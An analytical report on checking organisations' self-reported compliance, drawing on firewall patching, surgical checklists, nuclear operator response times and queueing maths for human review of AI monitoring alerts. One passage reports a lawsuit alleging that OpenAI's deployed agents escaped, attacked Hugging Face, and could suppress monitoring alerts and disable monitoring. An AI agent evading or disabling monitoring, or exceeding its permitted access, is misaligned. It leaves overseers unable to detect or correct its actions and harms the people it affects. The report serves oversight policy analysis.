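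A ticked box looks the same to an auditor whether or not the check was done, so its value as evidence depends on how often staff tick it after skipping the check. Suppose, for illustration, that staff do a required check 80% of the time and tick the box 99% of the times they do it. If they also tick it 90% of the times they skip the check, a tick raises the probability that the check was done from 80% to only about 81%. If they tick it just 10% of the times they skip the check, the probability rises to about 98%. Heavy workload probably makes records less informative, because the person who was too busy to do the check is often the person who fills in the form, sometimes for several cases together at the end of a shift.

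### Firewalls marked as patched

In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *ED 25-03*, a binding emergency directive that gave federal civilian agencies about a day to secure their Cisco firewalls and a week to report that they had done so. Firewalls control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and skilled attackers were getting in through two previously unknown flaws in Cisco's devices. Agency staff had to find every affected device, send CISA a copy of the memory of those that faced the public internet, disconnect the models that Cisco was about to stop supporting, and install the latest updates on the rest by 11:59 p.m. on 26 September. By 2 October each agency had to submit a complete inventory on CISA's template, with the actions taken and their results.

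A patch should be easy to report correctly, because it leaves a version number on the device that anyone with access can still read a month later.

On 12 November CISA announced that some of the reports were wrong. Agencies had marked devices as "patched" after updating them to a version that was still vulnerable, and attackers were exploiting such versions inside federal agencies, according to the statement quoted in Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed*. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) mentions multiple organisations that "believed they had applied the necessary updates". SecurityWeek reported that some agencies had been unable to find the latest software. These were most likely honest mistakes by people who had installed an update in a hurry and recorded that they had done so.

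CISA found the mistakes by analysing data that the agencies themselves had submitted. Presumably the reports gave a version number as well as a status, so an analyst could compare the number with a list of fixed versions. If so, the case supports asking firms for the underlying fact as well as the conclusion, since an official can check a version number but not the word "patched" alone. CISA would still have missed an agency that typed the wrong number or left a device off its inventory. CISA did not say how many entries were wrong, so outsiders cannot tell how common the mistakes were.

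Agencies also use cloud services run by outside companies, whose firewalls they can't inspect. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves these services, told agencies in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025) to assume that a provider was unaffected if it hadn't responded. Agencies therefore couldn't tell a provider that had checked all its devices and found nothing to report from one whose security team had never opened the message.

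The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, counted unpatched devices without relying on anyone's report. Help Net Security noted that it still detected about 48,000 in early October and a little over 32,000 by mid-November. The devices had many kinds of owners, mostly in the United States, so the figures don't measure how well federal agencies did. But they show that an outsider can sometimes observe a device's condition directly, at least when the device faces the internet.

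An accurate record can show that an agency installed a required update, but not that the device is secure. In April 2026, CISA disclosed that hackers had installed malware on one agency's firewall before the directive came out and had used it to regain access that March. The Record's *CISA: US agency breached through Cisco vulnerability* reports that the update closes the original flaws but leaves the malware in place. CISA had noticed suspicious connections through its continuous monitoring. It revised the directive and ordered every agency to check for the malware, including those that had installed the right updates on time.

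### Checklists in the operating theatre

Surgical teams face a problem closer to the pilots', because several busy people have to stop and do something brief at a set moment. The World Health Organization's 2009 surgical safety checklist has three parts, for use before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation.

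Hospitals in Colorado reported that they used surgical safety checklists as standard practice, but a statewide survey found that use was inconsistent. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, measured actual use by direct observation. Trained team members at ten hospitals watched operations, noted which parts of the checklist staff completed, and submitted 854 observations, between 24 and 106 from each hospital. Compliance was lower than the hospitals had reported and differed between surgical specialties. The true shortfall may have been larger, since these hospitals had joined a project to improve quality and people tend to be more careful when watched.

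Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, compared recorded compliance with observed practice for the same 142 operations at a children's hospital in Houston. The hospital's data showed 100% compliance with the checks required before the first incision. Observers saw staff carry out an average of four of the 13 checks, and staff did not complete all 13 in any operation. A record that shows 100% regardless of what staff do provides no information about their performance.

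Observing operations costs far more than collecting forms, so hospitals do it less. *Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Sendlhofer, Mosbacher and colleagues, 2015) reports on 305 operations observed over two test runs in one pilot unit at a hospital in Graz. Teams used the checklist in 77.1% of the 175 operations in the first run, even though they were being observed during a trial. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) combined structured interviews with observation at the University Hospital of Basel, two years after the hospital introduced the checklist. Interviews can establish what staff know and what they believe they do, but the Basel team had to observe staff to find out what they actually did.

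By contrast, Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, used self-reported data, which let them cover at least 200 operations at each of 15 hospital sites. The total of at least 3,000 operations in five months is several times what the Colorado observers covered. A sensible programme would probably use both methods, collecting self-reports from every site and sending observers to a few randomly chosen ones to estimate how inaccurate the self-reports are.

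Ontario relied on reports alone to monitor hospitals' use of surgical safety checklists. It made hospitals publish their rates of use from 2010, and they reported that use was almost universal. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted the checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share who died in hospital or within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the share with complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise.

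This result has at least three possible explanations. The checklist may prevent few deaths even when teams use it properly. Three months may be too short to see a benefit. Or the reported rates may have been wrong in the same way as the Houston records. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued roughly this in an editorial published with the study, where he said the most likely explanation was that teams had not really used the checklist. In terms of the formula *h*(1 − *pe*), the study measured the remaining harm, and a disappointing figure could come from a low *p* or a low *e*. According to the hospitals' reports, *p* was close to one, but without observers in the room, Urbach and colleagues could not confirm this.

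### What AI developers publish about themselves

Developers of frontier AI models use software to monitor their models and flag suspicious behavior, and a person may then have to read the alerts. Suppose a reviewer receives 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If a careful reading takes three minutes, the reviewer can do 160 and must skim or skip the other 240. A regulator would want to know about this shortfall before an incident occurs, and each current rule can be judged by whether it would reveal it.

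California's SB 53 would almost certainly not reveal a backlog in human review. It requires large developers to publish a framework every year that describes how they identify, mitigate and govern catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. They may redact proprietary or security-sensitive details. A framework can truthfully describe a monitoring system with trained human reviewers even if one of them is 240 alerts behind. Like a new page in a flight manual, it describes a procedure without showing that people carry it out on time, but here the developer also writes the page. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the law a requirement for transparency "rather than regulatory control".

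On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape while assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If a court agrees, those assurances will have been unlawful under California's unfair competition law. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

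According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wrote in the complaint that OpenAI had reported finding that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that could happen on Maria's shift, a low alert count in the records could mean either that she had a quiet day or that a model had suppressed the alerts.

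Article 91 of the EU's AI Act at least lets the European Commission choose what to ask. The Commission can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, and has been sending such requests since late August 2026. It could ask for the number of alerts per reviewer per shift and the median time to close one, which would show Maria's problem if the firm answered accurately. The answer would still be the firm's own statement, but an incorrect or misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the firm has a reason to look up the figures before it replies.

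The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A signatory that let its reviewers fall far behind would face no legal penalty under the accord and would not have to disclose its backlog figures.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require an outside audit of frontier developers. Its SB 315, enacted in the summer of 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have revenue above 500 million dollars a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each of these developers must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, explains that the auditor examines whether the developer has complied and assesses its internal controls for compliance.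 The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have some knowledge of frontier model safety. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Whether this auditor would find Maria depends largely on what her employer has promised. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit checks compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework. If the firm has committed to having a trained person read every alert within an hour, the auditor can ask for the alert queue and see that this isn't happening. The auditor has little to test if the firm has promised only "appropriate human review". The law therefore gives developers an unfortunate incentive to promise less, because doing so makes their audits easier. The assessment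 of internal controls works against this incentive, since an auditor who follows normal practice would look at how the alert review operates as well as how the firm designed it.

An audit that samples shifts at random can also miss the overloaded ones. Suppose Maria works 250 shifts a year and has far too many alerts on five of them, when a new model goes into testing. An auditor who examines 25 of her shifts at random will miss all five about 59% of the time. An unread alert may well do the most harm on those five shifts, so a competent auditor would deliberately choose the busiest shifts. Even then, the question is whether the developer has "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and five overloaded shifts might not count as a substantial failure.

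Maria could also report that she can't keep up. Large developers in Illinois must keep an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law may have been written for larger scandals, but as the reviewer, Maria is the one person who certainly knows about the problem, and her report would arrive months before the auditor does. She might hesitate if she thinks the backlog reflects badly on her.

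### California's auditors

California signed two auditing laws in September 2026, but neither seems to require frontier developers to have an audit. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes arrangements for audits, although its headline suggests that they are mandatory. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI systems for safety and risk. In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies whether outside verification of developers' safety filings should become compulsory, which suggests that it is not compulsory now.

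According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order requires criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027. A buyer can use a registry to check that an auditor meets the state's standards, but will learn nothing about Maria until somebody hires the auditor and gives them access to the alert queue.

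On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts who want the state to go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency. The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would matter if the person reading the alerts worked for an outside supplier. Legislators can introduce bills based on these proposals from 7 December.

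### Whose word to take

Participants in this debate disagree about how much outside checking developers' statements need and who should do it, but none openly proposes relying on the statements alone.

The most developed defence of starting with the firms is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It argues that developers hold much of the relevant expertise and that the technology changes too fast for a legislature to write good rules in advance. A law like SB 53 therefore leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The title phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared after Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required outside audits. Singer and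 colleagues concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. This is a large concession, because without that capacity the state can only trust what developers claim.

Critics think the order is wrong. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the California report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient", which the report supports with the tobacco companies' record of distorting what the public knew. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". The Cisco and surgical cases support the critics, even though no one in them acted in bad faith. The federal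 agencies had good reason to want their firewalls fixed, and many of their colleagues in other organisations made the same mistake.

Opponents of compulsory audits have raised three objections, the simplest of which is cost. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that AI oversight might be impossible and too expensive, and that laws of this kind go out of date almost immediately.

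Confidentiality is harder, because evaluators need data that developers may not want to share. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said it had only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024. Illinois requires that auditors have access to unredacted material.

Auditors are also scarce. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that no credible system of independent audits exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The association has an interest in saying so, but the field is small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the California office that receives developers' incident reports. With so few experts, most auditors will have worked for a developer or will hope to.

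Auditors also need the goodwill of the developers who hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Newsom's panel wants the state to license auditors, with the power to revoke a licence, and to consider assigning them so that developers don't choose their own. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later advised on the Carnegie report, favours a smaller role for the state. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that private bodies can do much of the verifying of safety claims, and that no single licensing agency could cover the range of frontier AI risks. Private verification is still compatible with state assignment, since the state could assign private auditors, who then wouldn't depend on the developer for next year's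 contract.

All three objections are strongest against tests of the models themselves, which take rare skills, expensive computing and access to a developer's most valuable secrets. They are much weaker against a check on Maria, because the monitoring software probably already records how many alerts she received and how long she spent on each, and an ordinary auditor could compare the two in a spreadsheet. These figures would reveal little about how the model works, although a developer might reasonably keep them from the public so that attackers can't learn when alerts go unread. The auditor would still lack a defensible figure for how long it takes to read an alert properly. The three minutes in this example are invented, and a developer whose reviewers average 72 seconds could claim that 72 seconds is enough.

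## Calculating whether people have time to act

Whether 72 seconds is long enough to read an alert depends on what the reader has to find in it and how soon. Nuclear regulators have faced this kind of question since the 1970s, because some reactors rely on a person to open a valve or switch over a pump within a certain time after an accident. Before accepting such an action as a safeguard, they want the plant's owner to estimate the time available and the time required, and to show a sensible margin between them. The owner can do this before building the plant, so it is the earliest evidence of feasibility a regulator can get.

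### The American search for a standard time

In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed an open safety issue about how much time operators should have to act for a plant to be allowed to rely on them instead of automatic equipment. In some reactors, if a pipe broke and cooling water escaped, pumps would inject water from a storage tank. Operators had to switch the pumps to recirculating the used water before the tank ran dry, and the time they had depended on the size of the break.

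A general rule would have forced plants to automate some of these actions, so in 1982 the agency's staff estimated whether automation was worth the money. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, they assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 in the stressful period just after an accident and once in 1,000 later on. They concluded that automation would spare the public 7,800 man-rem of radiation (one man-rem is a dose of one rem to one person) at a cost of $72 million, or about $9,200 per man-rem.

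The staff also warned that a more careful analysis could change this ratio by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. At the extremes, the cost would have been $92 or $920,000 per man-rem, so the estimate was a poor basis for deciding whether to automate.

The NRC closed the issue in 2000 with no new requirements. It reasoned that plants had since dealt with the concern through better training, simulators, symptom-based emergency procedures, and a risk study of every plant. The agency's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, agreed in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), but they asked to see the staff's evaluation of an industry standard on operator response times before the agency endorsed the standard.

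The NRC also worked on ways to judge individual proposals. It had planned a standard for screening those that would add to operators' burdens. Higgins and O'Hara (2000), in *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions*, suggested risk-based criteria for cases where a plant wants to replace an automatic action with a manual one.

### Thirty minutes without help

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that a nuclear plant's safety systems should start automatically if a fault develops quickly, and should then cope for about 30 minutes without human help. A designer might meet this with a larger tank of cooling water, so that nobody has to refill it during that time.

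ONR acknowledges that the figure isn't based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ for every plant and every fault. It chose the figure to make designers provide large enough safety systems. People are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when many alarms sound at once and nobody yet understands the situation.

The 30 minutes start when the plant indicates to the operator that a safety system is needed. A designer may count on the operator's action only from minute 30, or from the moment the operator would be ready if that is later. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the fault itself, which is less strict if the fault takes a while to show.

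Suppose an operator needs 12 minutes to understand a fault and 10 to act, and the safety system must start by minute 45. The operator would probably finish at minute 22, but in the calculation the action starts at minute 30 and finishes at minute 40, which is still in time. If the system had to start by minute 35, the design would fail the test even though the operator would probably succeed. ONR accepts this kind of error because it is far more dangerous to pass a design when the operator would act too late.

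Operators may still act earlier. They can start a safety system themselves or try to restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is working correctly and still needed. Owners of older plants can also ask ONR to accept an early action as part of their safety case. They must explain why automation isn't reasonably practicable and show that the operator has enough time, allowing for other tasks and a margin for uncertainty. ONR also expects an unmistakable alarm, a simple action, feedback that the action has worked, and regular training.

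The guide gives a crane driver as an example of someone who can reasonably respond faster. The driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop. When someone has to leave the control room to act, ONR wants at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the task itself.

The assumption applies to the faults a plant is designed to withstand. For rarer and more severe accidents, ONR accepts best estimates of response times, but it advises caution because operators will have experienced such events only in exercises.

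### When people replace a fire barrier

The most detailed American guidance concerns fires. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of systems meant to back each other up. Rules from 1980 therefore require plants to separate such systems by a three-hour fire barrier, by a one-hour fire barrier plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system, or by more than 20 feet of clear space plus the same detectors and sprinklers.

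In the early 1990s a widely used barrier material, Thermo-Lag, turned out not to last as long as it should. Some plants responded by relying on people to go to a valve or circuit breaker during a fire and operate it by hand. They did so without the agency's approval, and in 2002 it told the industry that this broke the rules. The agency then drafted a rule that would have allowed these actions under set conditions. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, objected to letting such actions replace physical protection. It pointed out that an earlier draft of the criteria had drawn more than 400 public comments, most of them opposed.

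The NRC dropped the rule because it would not have reduced exemption requests as intended. It kept the criteria and published them in 2007 as *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852) to help its staff judge those requests. A plant that meets the criteria does not necessarily comply with the fire rules, since the staff also consider what other protection there is.

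The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if it is possible within the available time, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it dependably under somewhat different conditions. Both judgments are predictions, so a crew might not perform even a reliable action during an actual fire.

Two of the criteria concern time. To show that an action is feasible, the plant estimates how much time is available for it during a fire and compares this with how long a crew takes to diagnose the problem, get to the right place, act and confirm the result. To show that the action is reliable, the plant must also have enough extra time to cover factors the demonstration did not include. The table summarises the other criteria.

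| Criterion | What the plant should show | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | People can reach the place, work there and leave safely | Heat, smoke, radiation or darkness |
| Equipment | The fire leaves it working and accessible | Damage jams a valve so that nobody can turn it by hand |
| Indications | Instruments show that the action is needed and that it worked | The fire causes a false reading |
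| Communications | Staff can talk to each other despite noise and masks | Staff have to walk to a clear area to talk |
| Portable equipment | Keys, ladders and tools are in a known place | Somebody has moved the key |
| Protective equipment | Staff can get it quickly and have trained in it | A mask limits what the wearer can see |
| Procedures and training | Written steps exist and everyone who may need them has practised | Staff study an unfamiliar procedure during the fire |
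| Staffing | Every shift has enough people without conflicting duties | The person who must close the valve is also fighting the fire |
| Demonstration | A randomly chosen crew finishes in the time available | The plant picks its most recently trained crew |

The demonstration tests the other criteria together. Crew members should start from their normal locations, fetch tools from where they are normally kept, and wear breathing apparatus if they would wear it in a real fire. Complex actions need further demonstrations from time to time, but ordinary training can cover simple ones.

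A single demonstration can't cover every crew and every fire. A fire may destroy equipment within minutes or smoulder for hours. A handwheel may be stiff, a door locked or a floor wet. People differ in strength, memory and how they react to smoke or time pressure. The NRC deals with the differences between fires mainly in the estimate of the time available, where a plant can assume the worst, for instance that the fire destroys everything in a room at once. The plant needs extra time to allow for the differences between people and for conditions that the demonstration can't safely reproduce.

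In 2004 the agency tried to establish how much extra time would be enough. It found no data that it could use directly, and it judged that the industry standard on response times had too little relevant data and no clear technical basis for this purpose. It therefore asked six experts to estimate the extra time for sample tasks.

In one task, a crew would notice a fire and pull fuses to keep certain valves closed, which took nine minutes in an assumed demonstration. The experts' first estimates of the additional time a real fire might require ranged from one to 30 minutes, but after a discussion they ranged from nine to 18. After three more examples, the group agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time.

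The experts may have agreed because they had learned from one another, or because some had deferred to their colleagues. NRC warns that a dominant member can sway such a group. It published the exercise as an illustration and does not require plants to use the factor of two. The factor does at least guard against the known tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. In an extreme case available to the experts, a complex job estimated at 30 minutes took almost 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration.

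### A margin of eight minutes

In an invented case, a cooling system fails and the operators have 30 minutes to open a valve in another building. They take four minutes to notice the alarm, eight to diagnose the failure, and 10 to travel and open the valve. The time required is 22 minutes, which leaves a margin of eight.

If the operator is on the telephone when the alarm sounds and notices it five minutes later than in the demonstration, the margin falls to three minutes. If a second alarm also interrupts the diagnosis, and the operator spends six minutes finding out that it isn't urgent, the time required rises to 33 minutes and the crew opens the valve three minutes too late. Nobody did anything unreasonable, and either delay alone would have left the crew enough time.

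The margin also has to cover differences between crews. If their times are normally distributed with an average of 22 minutes and a standard deviation of four, about 2% of crews will take longer than 30 minutes. The five-minute distraction raises the average to 27, and about 23% will be late. The action is feasible in both cases, but it would be hard to call it reliable with the distraction.

Even without any distraction, the action takes 22 minutes and fails the experts' test, since twice that is 44. It would also fail under the British assumption, because the 10 minutes of travel and work would start only at minute 30. A regulator that took either approach would probably want the valve to open automatically. But if the plant stationed someone beside the valve and cut the last step from 10 minutes to three, the action would take 15 minutes and just pass the experts' test.

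### How often people fail

A regulator can't tell from a time margin how likely people are to fail, because they can have plenty of time and still misread the situation. ONR reminds its inspectors that time is never the only influence on how operators perform and may not be the main one. It therefore also expects a *human reliability analysis*, which estimates the probability that people will fail at each action that safety depends on.

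The analyst typically divides the task into steps, gives each a basic probability of failure, and then adjusts these probabilities for stress, unclear displays, poor training or anything else that affects the work. For the crew in the example, suppose the basic probability is 1 in 100 for the diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for opening the valve, and the analyst multiplies both by five because other alarms are sounding. The probability that the crew fails is then about 5.5%. A second analyst who multiplies by two gets about 2.2%. The results differ because the analysts disagree about the effect of the other alarms, and they would need good data to settle that.

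Such data are scarce because serious accidents are rare. Crews in simulators can provide some, but they know that nobody is in danger. Assumed response times can be badly wrong, as they were for the pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes. The analysis is probably more useful for comparing designs than for predicting failures, because two analysts who disagree about the multiplier may still agree that a clearer display would help more than a shorter walk.

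### The credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries often apply a fixed limit instead of doing the detailed analysis. Their engineers multiply the expected frequency of a hazard by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. Rajeshkumar M. (2026), in *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, writes that an operator's response to an alarm is usually assumed to fail at least one time in 10. The response can therefore reduce the calculated risk by a factor of 10 at most, unless a human reliability analysis supports more.

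In his example, an operator closes the wrong valve about once in 10 years, which could damage a pump and injure people, and the tolerable rate is one such accident in 1,000 years. If somebody answers the alarm nine times in 10, the error goes unanswered about once in 100 years, so an automatic shutdown can fail one time in 10 and still meet the target. If the alarm isn't counted, the shutdown can fail only one time in 100 and would probably cost more. Overestimating how often operators respond may therefore lead a plant to buy a less reliable automatic system than it needs.

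To claim even this much credit, a plant needs a clear alarm, a written response, and operators who have trained for it and shown that they can finish in time. The person who answers the alarm must also not be the one who caused the problem, so in the example a second operator has to respond. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) explains that whatever caused the first mistake, such as fatigue, distraction or too much work, is probably still present when the alarm sounds.

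Bridges, an industry consultant, is more optimistic about people than many of the companies he describes, and points out that an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. But he also wants operators to be able to finish within half the time before the process becomes unsafe, the same factor of two that the nuclear experts chose. He also requires more than five minutes for a response from the control room and more than 10 minutes for one in the plant.

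Another reason for the limit may be the amount of evidence needed to justify a higher figure. If operators fail one time in 10, the chance that they pass 29 drills in a row is about 5%, so 29 straight successes are reasonable evidence that they fail less often than that. Showing that they fail less than one time in 100 takes 299 straight successes. Bridges suggests that one drill per operator per alarm may be needed each year. At that rate, a plant with 10 operators would need about three years to justify a factor of 10 and 30 years to justify a factor of 100, by which time most of the operators would have retired.

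An AI developer that counts human review as a safeguard could collect this evidence much faster. A reviewer who handles 400 alerts in a shift probably wouldn't recognize 10 of them as tests, so running 299 tests would take about 30 shifts. A developer that claims more than a tenfold risk reduction from human review without such testing would be asking for more trust than a refinery normally gets.

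### A queue of alerts

The nuclear calculation assumes that someone is free to respond when the alarm sounds. A person who reviews alerts about an AI system is often still busy with an earlier one, so the time required includes a wait. Maria, the overloaded reviewer, had enough work for two and a half people, so her queue could only grow. But long waits also occur at desks with enough staff on average, as the following calculation shows. All its figures are illustrative.

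Suppose 40 alerts arrive per hour, at random times. A review takes four minutes on average. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The alerts create 160 minutes of work per hour. Three reviewers can do 180, so they are busy 89% of the time.

The average wait depends on how often the desk holds each number of alerts, counting both those under review and those in the queue. In the long run, the number must rise from zero to one as often as it falls from one to zero, and the same is true of every other pair of consecutive numbers. New alerts arrive at 40 an hour, and each busy reviewer finishes 15 an hour. The desk is therefore 40/15 times as likely to hold one alert as none, 40/30 times as likely to hold two as one, and 40/45 times as likely to hold three as two. Beyond three, the ratio stays at 40/45 because only three reviewers are working.

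If an empty desk has a weight of 1, the weights for one, two and three alerts are 2.67, 3.56 and 3.16, and each later weight is eight-ninths of the one before. The weights for three or more alerts add up to 28.44, and all the weights add up to 35.67. All three reviewers are therefore busy 28.44/35.67, or 80%, of the time, and 80% of new alerts have to wait.

An alert that has to wait has, on average, eight others ahead of it in the queue. Nine reviews must finish before a reviewer opens it, and three busy reviewers together finish one every 80 seconds, so its average wait is 12 minutes. The average wait for all alerts, including the 20% that somebody opens at once, is 0.80 × 12, or about 9.6 minutes.

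With a fourth reviewer, each is busy 67% of the time. By the same method, 38% of alerts have to wait, for three minutes on average, and the average wait across all alerts is about 1.1 minutes. Increasing staff by a third therefore cuts the average wait by almost 90%. With only three reviewers, each is idle for 11% of the shift, which a manager might mistake for a sign of overstaffing.

Reviewers can finish in time on average and still be too late for many alerts. Suppose an AI agent does its damage 15 minutes after the alert, and a reviewer can stop it at the end of a four-minute review. With three reviewers, the average review ends 13.6 minutes after the alert, 1.4 minutes before the damage. But each review has to start within 11 minutes of the alert, and about 32% of alerts wait longer than that with three reviewers, compared with about 1% with four.

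ONR recommends checking for what engineers call a cliff edge, where a small delay could cause a sudden failure, and this desk has one. If reviews take 4.4 minutes instead of four, three reviewers can finish 40.9 an hour, barely more than the number that arrive. If this continued for weeks, the average wait would rise to about 63 minutes. At 4.5 minutes, the reviewers have no spare time and the queue grows without limit. A slightly more complicated kind of alert or a few unplanned breaks could cause this.

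The formula also assumes that alerts arrive independently, but a single fault may set off many together. Suppose that 30 extra alerts arrive at once when all the reviewers are busy and nothing is waiting. If the reviewers take them in order, the last one waits 40 minutes with three reviewers and 30 minutes with four. Within 11 minutes, three reviewers start about eight of the 30, and four start about 11. To reach all 30 in that time, the desk would need about 11 reviewers. Ordinary alerts also keep arriving, so three reviewers take six hours on average to clear the queue, and four take an hour and a half.

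The burst may be less serious if all 30 alerts concern the same agent and the first reviewer stops that agent. Sorting the alerts by urgency also helps. If software marks a tenth of the normal flow as urgent and three reviewers always take those alerts first, urgent alerts wait about 1.2 minutes and the rest wait about 10.5. However, a dangerous alert that the software marks as routine will wait longer than it would without sorting.

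A developer could also do what nuclear regulators prefer and make the first response automatic. If the system pauses an agent as soon as an urgent alert appears, a long queue delays the agent's work but no longer gives the agent time to do damage. However, every false alarm also stops legitimate work until somebody has looked at it. A developer that finds these interruptions unacceptable is relying on its reviewers to respond quickly, and should be able to show that they do.

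### What a regulator would need from a developer

To repeat this calculation for a real desk, a regulator would need these figures from the developer:

- how quickly each kind of problem can do harm, and how much of that time has passed when the alert appears
- how many alerts arrive in each hour, including the busiest hours of the year
- how long reviews take, including the longest ones, and how long a careful review needs
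- how many reviewers are on duty in each hour, and what else they have to do
- the order in which they take alerts, and the share that they open too late
- whether the system keeps running while an alert waits, and how long it takes to stop after someone gives the order

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act do not list these figures. The Commission can request them from providers of general-purpose models, and starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to ask developers for them. California's two-minute limit for redirecting driverless cars already fixes the time available, so the state needs only the manufacturer's response times. US pipeline companies must already check their controllers' workload every year, so a duty to review workload regularly would not be unusual.

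Most of these figures should be in the developer's logs and staff rotas. But the developer would have to test its reviewers on alerts with known problems to find out how long a careful review takes.

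## Simulator trials and experiments with human overseers

The plant with the eight-minute margin has only predicted what its operators will do. To test the prediction, it can simulate a cooling system failure in a simulator and time how long a crew takes to open the valve. An AI developer can similarly test its reviewers with alerts whose right answers it already knows. The value of either test depends mostly on who takes part and what else they have to do at the time.

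### Testing a control room

The NRC expects a trial of this kind, which it calls an integrated system validation, for new control rooms and for changes that may alter operators' tasks or workload. The plant's engineers have already checked each display and control against design guidelines by then, but according to NRC's *Standard Review Plan, 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016), such checks give only limited assurance that a crew can use everything together in a complicated accident. An operating plant must normally finish the validation before putting the change into use. The plan is guidance, so a plant may propose another method if it explains how that method satisfies the regulations.

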